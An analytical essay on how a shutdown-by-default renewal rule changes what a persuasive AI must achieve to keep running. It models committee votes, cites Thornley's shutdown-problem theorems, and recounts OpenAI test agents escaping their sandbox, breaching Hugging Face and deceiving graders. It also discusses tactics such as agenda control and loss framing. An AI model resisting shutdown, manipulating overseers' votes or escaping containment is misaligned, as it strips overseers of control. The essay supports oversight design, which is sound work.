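# How a shutdown-by-default rule changes what a persuasive AI must achieve

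## What does a shutdown-by-default rule change?

Under a shutdown-by-default rule, an AI system stops on a set date unless the people in charge of it act to renew it. Most software instead continues by default, running until somebody turns it off. The choice between the two is usually an administrative detail, but it becomes a question of control when the system can argue persuasively to the people who decide whether it runs, and behaves as though it had something to gain from staying on. To keep running under a shutdown-by-default rule, such a system has to persuade those people to renew it, rather than keep them from turning it off.

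The overseers are the people or bodies with authority to decide whether the system keeps running. The persuader is whoever tries to influence them to keep it running. This is usually the AI system itself, but sometimes it is a person arguing on the system's behalf, such as a manager whose targets depend on it. A renewal is an act by the overseers that lets the system run for another fixed period. A lapse is the shutdown that happens if there is no renewal.

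### One committee, two rules

Suppose a company uses an AI system to handle its purchasing, and a committee of five reviews the system at the end of every month for a year. A motion needs three votes to pass. Once stopped, the system stays off for the rest of the year. This is harsher than many real arrangements, but it simplifies the comparison.

| At the monthly review, the committee... | Continuation by default | Shutdown by default |
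|---|---|---|
| votes to keep the system | It runs on | It runs for another month |
| votes to stop the system | It stops | It stops |
| reaches no decision | It runs on | It lapses |

Only the bottom row differs. If the committee reached a decision every month, and reached it on the same grounds, the two rules would produce identical years. The direct effect of a shutdown-by-default rule comes entirely from the months when members are away, the meeting overruns or no motion gets its three votes. (Whether the rule also changes how members vote when they do vote is a question for the evidence on defaults.)

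The persuader needs three of the five members under either rule. Under continuation by default, it needs three not to vote for a motion to stop, and a member who abstains, leaves early or never opens the papers counts towards the three. Under shutdown by default, it needs three to turn up and vote for renewal, so the same inattentive member counts against it. Delay, confusion and a crowded agenda, which help a persuader under continuation by default, therefore hurt it under shutdown by default.

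When nobody calls a stop, harm can follow even where stopping is easy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, though anyone there had the authority to. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

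Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the analysis retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was either the legal authority to stop the system or the technical capacity to do so, so the figure reflects more than inattention. An expiry date might supply the missing authority, since nobody needs a special power to stop a system whose permission has run out, but it would not supply the technical capacity.

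### Why a system might try to influence the decision

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It arises with agents that know people can shut them down, can interfere, and pursue some goal, because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. Thornley needs only that the agent acts as if it had preferences. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that does not pose the problem, since it does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent them from doing so.

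Thornley models an agent that chooses among three actions before anyone can press the button. If the agent chooses Leave, it doesn't interfere with the button and expects someone to press it with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. By the first of Thornley's three theorems, the agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it.

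The proof needs six conditions. Some are hard to give up in a useful agent, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of the outcome it prefers. The condition that the agent does not mind manipulating the button in itself is more promising to drop, because developers could try to train the agent to dislike manipulation. Thornley doubts that they could become confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, given how poorly anyone can predict or explain what trained systems do.

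The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. Consider an agent that has the job of discovering facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it may discover from zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If its preferences are both complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of the pairs. In the rest it prefers one run to the other, so it will often have a reason to influence the button.

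The third theorem concerns patient agents, which are willing to give up something now for more later. In some cases, such an agent will also give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. For the purchasing system, that could mean spending effort in March to influence the vote in June. The theorems show which conditions a designer would have to break to prevent this behavior, but not that every capable agent must behave this way. Thornley is exploring agents with incomplete preferences as a possible solution.

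Under a shutdown-by-default rule, a renewal button replaces the shutdown button, and the system stops unless somebody presses it. The core of the argument doesn't depend on which outcome requires a press. An agent that prefers to keep running still picks the action that gives it the best chance of running, so it still has an incentive to influence the committee. That action is now Cause, getting the committee to press the button, instead of Prevent. An unusual agent that prefers to be off no longer needs to cause a press, and can get what it prefers by keeping the committee from deciding.

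An AI could also stay on without influencing the committee. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or ignore the request and open a new chat window. The choice of default bears on the first method, influencing the person who decides. A system that can defeat an off-switch can probably defeat an expiry date too, so comparing the two rules makes sense only for a system that stops when a vote or an expiry date requires it.

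Carey and Everitt also call a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent proceed has a lower expected value than stopping it. Needless requests do not count against vigilance, so a person who always requests shutdown is vigilant. If a committee stops paying attention under continuation by default, its silence amounts to never requesting shutdown, so it fails to be vigilant in the first month in which the system ought to stop. Under shutdown by default, the same silence amounts to always requesting shutdown, so the committee is vigilant, though it may lose a system worth keeping.

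### Default, status quo and burden of proof

People who argue about such rules often fail to distinguish the default, the status quo and the burden of proof. The default is the outcome that follows if nobody acts. The status quo is the present state of affairs. The burden of proof is how confident overseers must be before they may choose a given outcome.

When a system continues by default, its default and its status quo are the same, which makes them easy to confuse. Under a renewal rule they differ, because the system is running but will shut down unless it is renewed. Under either rule, on the day of the June review the purchasing system is running and handling orders, and some of the staff have forgotten how they managed without it. Members who feel that switching it off is the drastic step may therefore still feel that way after the company adopts a renewal rule.

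On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez recounts that access was restored in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block a known method of bypassing the safeguards. The withdrawal changed the default along with the models' status. Before the order, they would have kept running if nobody acted, and once withdrawn they would have stayed off. Neither situation matches the one a renewal rule creates, in which a model is running but will stop if nobody acts.

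The burden of proof can be set separately from the default. Under shutdown by default, the company could tell its committee to renew the purchasing system unless a member produces evidence of harm. A persuader could meet this very light burden by getting the item onto the agenda and getting three members to attend. Under continuation by default, the company could tell members to vote for a stop unless they are sure that the system is safe. The persuader would then face a demanding standard whenever the committee voted, but the system would keep running if it didn't vote.

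### The 30-minute rule at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted something close to that last arrangement in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so the agents kept running despite any doubts the staff had.

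Under the new rule, responders who are in doubt pause the activity instead of letting it continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also reports the 30-minute limit.

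OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) specifies that the 30-minute clock starts when the page reaches the responders. A separate 30-minute target covers the time between the monitors detecting the activity and the alert going out, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone is on schedule. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

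To avoid a pause, the responders must convince themselves within half an hour that the alarm is false. Nobody has to show that the danger is real. A flagged agent trying to explain away its behaviour would therefore have to convince the responders in that time, and a merely plausible explanation would not prevent the pause. The July incident did not test this. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents that tried to deceive the automated graders of their tasks, but OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

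Under the rule, a human must still act to pause the agent, so it keeps running if the paged staff do not respond. OpenAI has shifted the burden of proof considerably, but continuing is still the default. It intends to change that too. The technical report mentions infrastructure, still in development, that would terminate evaluations if the paged staff do not respond within a short period, which would be shutdown by default in the full sense. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since told members of Congress about such work.

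OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that already stops a model by default when equipment fails. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. But if the system is working and people fail to decide, output continues.

Even with automatic termination, the OpenAI arrangement would differ from the monthly committee because an alarm starts the 30 minutes, so a system that never trips the monitors never has to pass the test. The committee's renewal falls due on a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Hardware could enforce a similar rule. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid operating licence, according to Axios.

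The purchasing committee is the simpler case for testing what such rules achieve, because it has a fixed calendar and no alarms. It meets twelve times under both rules, so the main claim for shutdown by default rests on an unequal comparison. The claim is that the persuader must win all twelve renewals under shutdown by default, but need only avert one shutdown decision under continuation by default. If that is right, a company could make the persuader's task much harder without making its overseers any wiser or more attentive.

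## Must the persuader now win every renewal?

To run for the whole year, the purchasing system must get through all twelve monthly reviews, whether the default is shutdown or continuation. Under continuation by default, a committee that votes down a motion to stop in March can hear another in April, and the system's opponents need to win only once. The two rules differ in the months when the committee makes no decision, so it is wrong to say that the persuader must win every review under one rule and only one review under the other.

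### One month, then twelve

Let *m* be the decision probability, the chance that the committee reaches any decision at a given review. Let *c* be the continuation probability, the chance that it chooses to keep the system running, given that it decides.

Under continuation by default, the system stops only if the committee decides against it, so its chance of surviving the month is 1 − *m*(1 − *c*), or 1 − *m* + *mc*. Under shutdown by default, it survives only if the committee decides in its favour, which has probability *mc*. If *m* and *c* are the same under both rules, the difference is 1 − *m*, the chance that the committee makes no decision. This difference doesn't depend on *c*, so switching to shutdown by default lowers the chance of survival by the same number of percentage points for a persuader who wins nearly every vote as for one who loses most of them.

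Suppose the committee reaches a decision at 80% of its monthly reviews and 90% of its decisions favour the system. The system then survives a given month with probability 0.92 under continuation by default and 0.72 under shutdown by default. If the months are independent, its chance of lasting a year is 0.92¹², or 37%, under continuation by default and 0.72¹², or 2%, under shutdown by default. On average, the review that ends the system comes after about twelve and a half months under continuation by default and about three and a half under shutdown by default. If the committee always decides (*m* = 1), the chance of lasting the year is 28% under either rule.

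A modest monthly gap therefore grows into a large annual one. But most of the extra stops happen because the committee fails to vote, not because the persuader loses a vote. Under the renewal rule, the monthly chance of stopping is 28%, of which 20 percentage points come from the committee failing to vote and 8 from votes against the system.

How low *m* gets in practice is hard to measure. In Perez's incident records, somebody could have stopped the system but did not in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, while only 241 stops actually happened. That suggests people with the means to stop a harmful system often leave it running, but the figures can't be used as an estimate of *m*. They count incidents rather than monthly reviews, and some of those people may have considered a stop and decided against it. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include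 a harm that someone quietly averted. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible.

### If the rule changes the decisions

Assuming that *m* and *c* are the same under both rules simplifies the algebra, but a renewal date could plausibly change both. If *m*₁ and *c*₁ are the values under continuation by default, and *m*₂ and *c*₂ are the values under shutdown by default, the renewal rule is harder on the persuader only if *m*₂*c*₂ is less than 1 − *m*₁(1 − *c*₁).

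A deadline gives the chair a reason to hold the vote. Suppose the committee decides in only half of all months when silence keeps the system running, and favours the system 90% of the time, so that monthly survival is 95%. A renewal date raises the decision probability to 98%. With *c* still at 90%, survival falls to 88%. But if *c* rises to 97%, survival is back at 95% and the company has gained nothing from the change. (Whether overseers who renew again and again slip into approving by habit is a question for later evidence.)

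The timing of votes is another reason to expect a higher *c* under renewal. Without an expiry date, a motion to stop usually reaches the agenda only when somebody is worried. Renewals come up whether or not anyone is worried, so a larger share of them will be decided in the system's favor even if nobody has become easier to persuade. Anyone comparing the raw approval rates of the two arrangements would need to allow for this.

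The two rules also reward different efforts by the persuader. At the values used earlier, with *m* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.9, raising *c* by one percentage point through better arguments adds 0.8 points to monthly survival under either rule. Raising *m* by one point, which makes a vote more likely, lowers survival by 0.1 points under continuation by default and raises it by 0.9 points under shutdown by default. A persuader who wins most votes therefore gains little from keeping the question off the agenda under the first rule, but gains a lot from getting it decided under the second. For a poor persuader, with *c* at 0.3, raising *m* by one point lowers survival by 0.7 points under continuation by default and raises it by 0.3 points under shutdown by default.

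Under shutdown by default, the committee would welcome some of the persuader's efforts as help. A system that books the meeting and circulates the papers makes a decision more likely, though it also has some influence over what the papers contain.

### Overseers who stay persuaded

Multiplying twelve monthly chances together treats each month's decision as independent of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that the committee always decides, and that the persuader has a 40% chance of winning it over permanently at the start. If the persuader succeeds, the committee renews every month; otherwise, it renews with probability 0.9 each month.

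The chance of the first renewal is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 94%. The chance of all twelve is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9¹², or 57%, and it never falls below 40% however many rounds follow. If the rounds were independent, each with the same 94% chance, the chance of all twelve would be 48% and would tend to zero as more rounds were added. The difference arises because one conversion can secure all twelve votes. In general, for a given average chance of renewal in the first round, lasting differences between overseers make a long run of renewals more likely than it would be with independent rounds.

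A record of renewals can then be misleading. After twelve renewals, the chance that the committee is one that renews regardless has risen from 40% to 70%, and the chance of a thirteenth renewal is 97%. The twelve approvals are mostly evidence about the kind of committee the system has, but an outsider might count them as twelve separate findings that the system is sound.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives two reasons why people may fail to shut down an AI system when they should: they may have trouble assessing it, and they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. Both problems are likely to persist from one monthly review to the next, and both could affect all five members at once. Assuming independence between reviews and between members is therefore generous to the overseers.

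Permanent persuasion helps the persuader much less if the people it persuades do not attend. If the committee misses one review in five, even a committee that always favours the system has only a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of renewing it twelve times running. Once the 60% chance that the committee remains open-minded is included, the overall chance of survival is 4%, so the 40% floor no longer holds. Under continuation by default, the corresponding figure is 62%. Under the renewal rule, a persuader needs someone to make sure the vote happens, as well as members who will vote for renewal.

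Missed reviews can cluster too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a reorganisation stops the committee from meeting all year, and that otherwise it decides every month and favours the system 90% of the time. Any given month's review still has an 80% chance of taking place, but the system's chance of surviving the year is now 43% under continuation by default and 23% under shutdown by default. Under the second rule, the first missed renewal ends the system's run, so missing the other eleven makes no difference. The fall from 37% to 2% depends on missed reviews being scattered through the year.

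### Second attempts

There may be time for more than one vote before a renewal deadline. If supporters can bring the motion four times, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, the system has a 94% chance of being renewed. With monthly deadlines, its chance of surviving a year is 46%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if it gets only one vote each month.

Under continuation by default, retries help the side that wants to stop the AI. Four motions to stop in a month, each with a 10% chance of passing, give a 34% chance that at least one passes. Extra attempts favour whichever side has to act to avoid the default. A company that adopts a renewal rule but lets supporters ask for renewal as often as they like therefore loses much of the rule's benefit.

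A second attempt helps only if something might change in the meantime. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" in the Iran nuclear agreement, a mechanism that restores United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council votes to continue relief. On 19 September four countries voted to continue it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China planned a milder draft that would extend the arrangement for six months. An extension failed later that month, and all fifteen countries voted as they had before (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Treating the two votes as independent would have badly overstated the chance that the second would succeed.

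The US Congress had similar trouble in June 2026 with Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and was due to expire on 12 June. A procedural vote to extend it failed in the Senate a week before that, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House then failed to pass even a short-term extension on 11 June, as members left for a recess. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, this would be the first time the authority had expired. The failures of June 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how often a legislature fails to renew a law in time.

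A persuader who loses every vote may still dispute that the default took effect. The UN Secretariat treats the Iran sanctions as back in force since 27 September 2025 under the snapback, which restores them by default. In June 2026, Russia and China still maintained that nobody had validly triggered it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

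### Restarting a lapsed system

The annual figures so far are calculated as if a stop were final. If one later vote can restart a lapsed system, the chance of an unbroken year matters less than the share of time the system is running.

Suppose again that *m* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, and that the committee votes at each monthly review on a stopped system just as it would on a running one. Under shutdown by default, the system runs only in months for which the committee has decided in its favour, or 72% of them. Under continuation by default with restarts, each decision stands until the next one. Since 90% of decisions favour the system, it runs 90% of the time in the long run. The gap is *c*(1 − *m*), or 18 percentage points, and it no longer compounds. Under shutdown by default, the system has a 72% chance of running in the twelfth month, compared with 2% without restarts.

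Restarting may be harder than renewing, because a stopped AI system cannot argue its own case and has to rely on people who want it back. If a stopped system has a 20% chance of restarting each month, it runs about 42% of the time under shutdown by default and 71% under continuation by default. The restart rule can therefore matter more than the renewal rule, and a company has few examples to copy when writing one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies when operation may resume.

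### How many votes the persuader needs

The probabilities *m* and *c* describe the committee as a whole, but they depend on how many votes a motion needs. Suppose the company requires four of the five members to agree to depart from the default. Under continuation by default, opponents need four votes to stop the system, so the persuader can block them by winning two members. Under shutdown by default, it must win four. If it wins each member independently with probability 0.6 and everyone attends, its chance of success is 91% under the first rule and 34% under the second.

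| Votes needed to depart from the default | Survival under continuation by default | Survival under shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 68% | 68% |
| Four of five | 91% | 34% |
| All five | 99% | 8% |

Under simple majority nothing changes, because one side always has three votes. With a four-vote threshold, a committee that splits three to two in either direction reaches no decision. That happens 58% of the time, which is the gap between 91% and 34% before rounding. The 1 − *m* result still holds, but a committee can now reach no decision even when all its members vote.

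The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the default for rulings in trade disputes while keeping a unanimity rule. Under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, members adopted rulings only by consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling by objecting. A ruling now takes effect unless there is a consensus to reject it. As the WTO's *A unique contribution* explains, a country that wants to block one must persuade every other member, including its adversary in the case. Few committees overseeing an AI system would require unanimity, but wherever a departure from the default takes more than a simple majority, reversing the default still raises the number of votes needed by the side it used to favor, though by less.

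A company could also make the persuader's task harder without changing the default. If any one member can stop a system that otherwise continues, the persuader must keep the support of all five, so its chance of success is 8%, the same as when renewal must be unanimous. When everyone attends and votes, the system's survival depends only on how many members the persuader needs on its side.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that shutting down some systems should perhaps require full consensus among the overseers, while for others every stakeholder should have the authority to order a shutdown alone. Continuation is the default under both rules, but in the five-member committee the persuader has a 99% chance of surviving a review under the first and an 8% chance under the second.

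Critch and Krueger's simplest example of shared control is a program that will not run until several users enter their passwords. This is shutdown by default with a unanimity requirement. They warn that stakeholders might shut down a shared system so often that it becomes useless. Even if five password holders each favour running the system with an independent probability of 0.9, all five favour running it only 59% of the time. A malicious holder could also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, which is why Critch and Krueger want such access to be revocable and held by trustworthy institutions.

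Full attendance is rare, and absences make the default matter again even under simple majority. Suppose a motion needs votes from three of the five members, however many attend, and each member is absent one time in five. The persuader still has a 60% chance of winning over each member, so each has a 48% chance of attending and voting for the system and a 32% chance of attending and voting against it. The system's chance of survival is then 81% under continuation by default and 46% under shutdown by default, compared with 68% under either rule when everyone attends. If only the votes cast count, members who are absent or abstain don't affect the result, and the default applies only when there is a tie or nobody votes.

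If a valid meeting requires a quorum of four of the five members, any two can prevent a decision by staying away. Two allies of the system can therefore block a stop that the other three want under continuation by default, and two opponents can block a renewal in the same way under shutdown by default. If members exploit this fully, a simple majority with a quorum of four gives the same 91% and 34% as a four-vote threshold.

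A default rule can also change which side a veto helps. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. An ordinary resolution to restore the Iran sanctions would have needed Russia and China not to veto it. Under the snapback, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, so a veto by the United States, the United Kingdom or France could end the relief even though the members' powers had not changed.

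Thresholds may also affect how members vote on the merits. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) modelled a group that votes repeatedly on the same two options while circumstances change. In one version, the option the group last adopted stays in force until enough members agree to change it. This resembles continuation by default with restarts. In the other, the default is fixed and returns every period. Dziuda and Loeper treat this as equivalent to a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date.

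When each decision becomes the default for the next vote, members vote partly to secure a default they will want later. An opponent of the purchasing system might refuse to restart it in a busy month for fear of never getting it switched off again, and an enthusiast might refuse to stop it in a bad month for the opposite reason. Dziuda and Loeper found that this makes the group slower to respond to events, especially when a larger majority is required. In one of their examples, two very patient players who must both agree to any change are in complete gridlock, even though their current preferences coincide 64% of the time. Under simple majority the distortion disappears, because the median voter decides every time and need not protect a future default.

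With a fixed renewal date, members can consider only the coming month when they vote, which is a reason to adopt one even without a persuader. But this doesn't quite justify making shutdown the default. Dziuda and Loeper prove that, under certain conditions, some fixed default serves voters better than an inherited one, but which of the two options should be the default depends on the voters' preferences. For some committees, the better default would be for the system to come back on every month unless they vote to keep it off.

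### Which mistake is cheaper when nobody decides?

Making the persuader's task harder is useful only if the extra stops prevent more harm than they cause. Let *s* be the chance that the system is safe, *D* the harm from leaving an unsafe system running until the next review, and *L* the loss from stopping a safe one. When the committee reaches no decision, the expected loss is (1 − *s*)*D* if the system stays on and *sL* if it lapses. A lapse is better only if (1 − *s*)*D* is greater than *sL*.

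Suppose the company is 95% confident that its purchasing system is safe. A month of manual ordering would cost $50,000, and a month of bad orders from an unsafe system would cost $400,000. Letting the system keep running has an expected cost of $20,000 (5% of $400,000), while letting it lapse has an expected cost of $47,500 (95% of $50,000). The company should therefore let the system run when nobody decides.

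Now suppose the system also has administrator access to the company's network, and an unsafe one could do $20 million of damage in a month. Confidence in its safety and the cost of manual ordering are unchanged, but the expected cost of letting it keep running is now $1 million, so a lapse is much better. Administrator access raises the confidence needed to justify renewal from about 89% to 99.75%.

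Unnecessary stops can do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists harmful false alarms among the difficulties of using an AI off switch at the right time. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs the harm of stopping. The restart rule affects the size of *L*, as does an organisation's dependence on the system, which needs separate treatment. If the committee can restart the purchasing system next month, *L* is a month of lost work, but if a lapse in June is final, *L* is the work lost over the rest of the year. Easy restarts therefore reduce the harm from a lapse, but they also make the persuader's task easier.

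The right value of *s* is the probability that the system is safe given that the committee made no decision, and the committee's silence may be evidence about safety. Suppose the committee is silent in 20% of months when the purchasing system is safe. If an unsafe system tries to keep itself off the agenda, the committee might be silent in 60% of months when the system is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, a silent month then lowers the company's confidence that the system is safe from 95% to 86%. Letting the system keep running has an expected cost of about $55,000, compared with $43,000 for a lapse, which reverses the result of the first example. But if faults usually prompt a meeting, and the committee is silent in only 5% of months when the system is unsafe, silence raises confidence to nearly 99% and strengthens the case for letting the system run.

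Under a renewal rule, the committee's silence would shut the system down, so an unsafe system that wants to keep running would have to get the committee to decide. Suppose its efforts reduce the committee's silent months from 60% to 5%, and that the committee stops an unsafe system half the time when it does decide. The unsafe system's monthly chance of surviving falls from 80% under continuation by default to 47.5% under shutdown by default. Months without a decision account for only 5 points of that fall. The other 27.5 points come from votes that would not have happened under continuation by default, so most of the benefit depends on how well the committee judges what it hears. If the system can win 95% of its votes, its monthly chance of surviving falls only from 98% to about 90%.

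## Do people let a running system lapse?

When the purchasing system comes up for renewal in June, committee members who prefer things as they are will want to renew it, because it is already running. But renewal takes a vote, so members who would rather not act will let it lapse. If the system continued by default, both tendencies would keep it running, because doing nothing would also keep things as they are.

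In the earlier calculation, reluctance to act mostly lowers the decision probability, *m*, because the easiest way to avoid acting is not to hold a vote. Attachment to a running system mostly raises the continuation probability, *c*, once a vote takes place. If neither probability changed, switching to shutdown by default would lower the monthly probability of survival by 1 − *m*, but how much they do change is a psychological question.

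### Attachment to what is already running

The best-known experiments on the subject mostly treat the two tendencies as one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, define the status quo option as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". They gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year business students. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Some read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that a large part of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost very little.

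When no option was the status quo, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. That share rose to 47% when the great-uncle had already bought the bonds, and fell to 21% when he had bought something else. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a simple formula to all the questions of this type. If a share *N* of people choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*N* choose it when another option is.

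Suppose each committee member has a 50% chance of favouring the purchasing system when it is a fresh proposal. The formula raises that chance to 58.5% if members regard having the system as the status quo, and lowers it to 41.5% if they regard being without it as the status quo. If all five vote independently, the system wins a majority 66% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. The effect of a renewal rule therefore depends a good deal on which of the two it leads members to see as the status quo. The formula also gives the largest lift to unpopular options, such as a system that few members would adopt today. An option that only 10% of people would pick as a fresh proposal is picked by about 25% when it is the status quo.

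The participants were students answering hypothetical questions in class, without pay, and the committee figures are only an illustration. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real organisations, where people have lived with a choice, may have defended it in public, and may not notice they have a decision to make. They also found it in employees' actual choices of health plans and retirement investments. Researchers who later repeated four of the questionnaire scenarios found the bias again in choices about a budget, an investment portfolio and a job, but not convincingly in the choice of a car's colour.

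One of the 1988 experiments more closely resembles a renewal decision. The students ran a regional airline and leased a fleet for each of two years, submitting a separate decision each time, with no cost for switching. Among 28 students who received a good forecast and then a bad one, 57% leased the larger fleet in the bad year. Among 23 who received the bad forecast first, 43% did. Everyone had to write down a choice for the second year, so failure to act can't explain the difference, but the groups were small enough that chance could.

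### Reluctance to act

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tried to separate status quo bias from omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. They wrote scenarios in which change occurs unless somebody acts, as it does under a renewal rule. People preferred inaction even when it brought change, and they reacted more strongly to a bad outcome when an action had caused it, whether or not the action preserved the status quo. In a further task that did not require any action, Ritov and Baron found no bias towards the status quo. They concluded that apparent attachment to the status quo is at least partly omission bias.

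Baron and Ritov (1994) describe two other conditions of the experiment in *Reference points and omission bias*. When keeping the status quo and leaving it both required action, people showed no preference for keeping it. When both options led to something new, people still preferred the one that required no action. On this evidence, an overseer who would have left the purchasing system running under the old rule might as easily let it lapse under the new one.

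The psychologist Maurice Schweitzer also found that people favoured inaction when neither option was the status quo. But unlike people in the 1992 experiments, his participants also favoured the status quo when neither option was inaction. Baron and Ritov found a separate bias towards the status quo in their 1994 experiments. Both tendencies therefore seem to be real, although the bias towards the status quo appears less reliably.

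Once a committee chair calls a vote, members must raise a hand either to renew the system or to refuse renewal, so neither choice is inaction. Reluctance to act has most of its effect before the vote, when a member could ask to put renewal on the agenda and doesn't, or during the vote, if members can abstain. In the vote itself, little status quo bias may remain except any attachment members have to the system they already use. A rule that forces a vote on the due date could therefore remove much of the inertia that works against the persuader.

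People may also do nothing because they lack a reason to act. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia, and offered to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. The coins were worth the same, so fear of losing something valuable is a poor explanation. Gal argues that people need a motive to change anything, and that they often lack one because their preferences are vague. For example, a person may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to about $7.

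The coin test doesn't separate inaction from the status quo either, since keeping the coin meant both doing nothing and preserving the status quo. But if the missing motive is a motive to *act*, then members who are unsure about the purchasing system will leave it running under a rule that continues it by default and let it lapse under a rule that requires renewal. Doubt would then help the persuader under the first rule and hurt it under the second, as absence and delay do.

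The standard rival explanation is loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. Its prediction depends on the starting point from which people measure losses. A member who starts from the running system will see a lapse as the loss of its benefits. A member who starts from what happens if nobody acts will see renewal as taking on a risk in return for a benefit, and the risk will weigh more. Baron and Ritov found that the second starting point fitted their results better than a fixed comparison with the status quo. It would help a persuader to encourage the first starting point by describing the June vote as a decision about whether to take the system away.

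### Which mistake will the overseers regret?

Reversing the default also changes which mistake results from an action.

| Mistake | Continuation by default | Shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful system keeps running | Nobody acted | Members voted to renew it |
| A useful system stops | Members voted to stop it | Nobody acted |

Baron and Ritov told 62 Israeli students about two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels and could have made 10,000. One had considered switching shares but decided not to, and the other had switched. Forty-two students said the investor who had not switched felt better. The same number said so when both investors had lost money. When both had got the better of the two possible results, more students chose the investor who had switched, but the difference could have been due to chance.

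If overseers anticipate regret in the same way, a renewal rule makes them more wary of keeping a harmful system, because they will have voted to keep it, and less wary of losing a useful one. Both changes make it harder for the AI to persuade them to keep it running. The second may be a drawback for the company, since overseers could let a system lapse even when keeping it would do less harm.

An earlier vaccine experiment shows how large that error could be. People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from influenza, and that a vaccine would prevent the disease but could itself kill some children. Most would vaccinate only if the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov recount that the average limit among reluctant participants was about 5 in 10,000, so they would have refused a vaccine that cut the child's risk by a third or more.

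Researchers have not found this preference everywhere. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between judgments of acts and omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. Overseers expect other people to judge them, so the stronger effect on blame may matter as much as the weaker effect on decisions.

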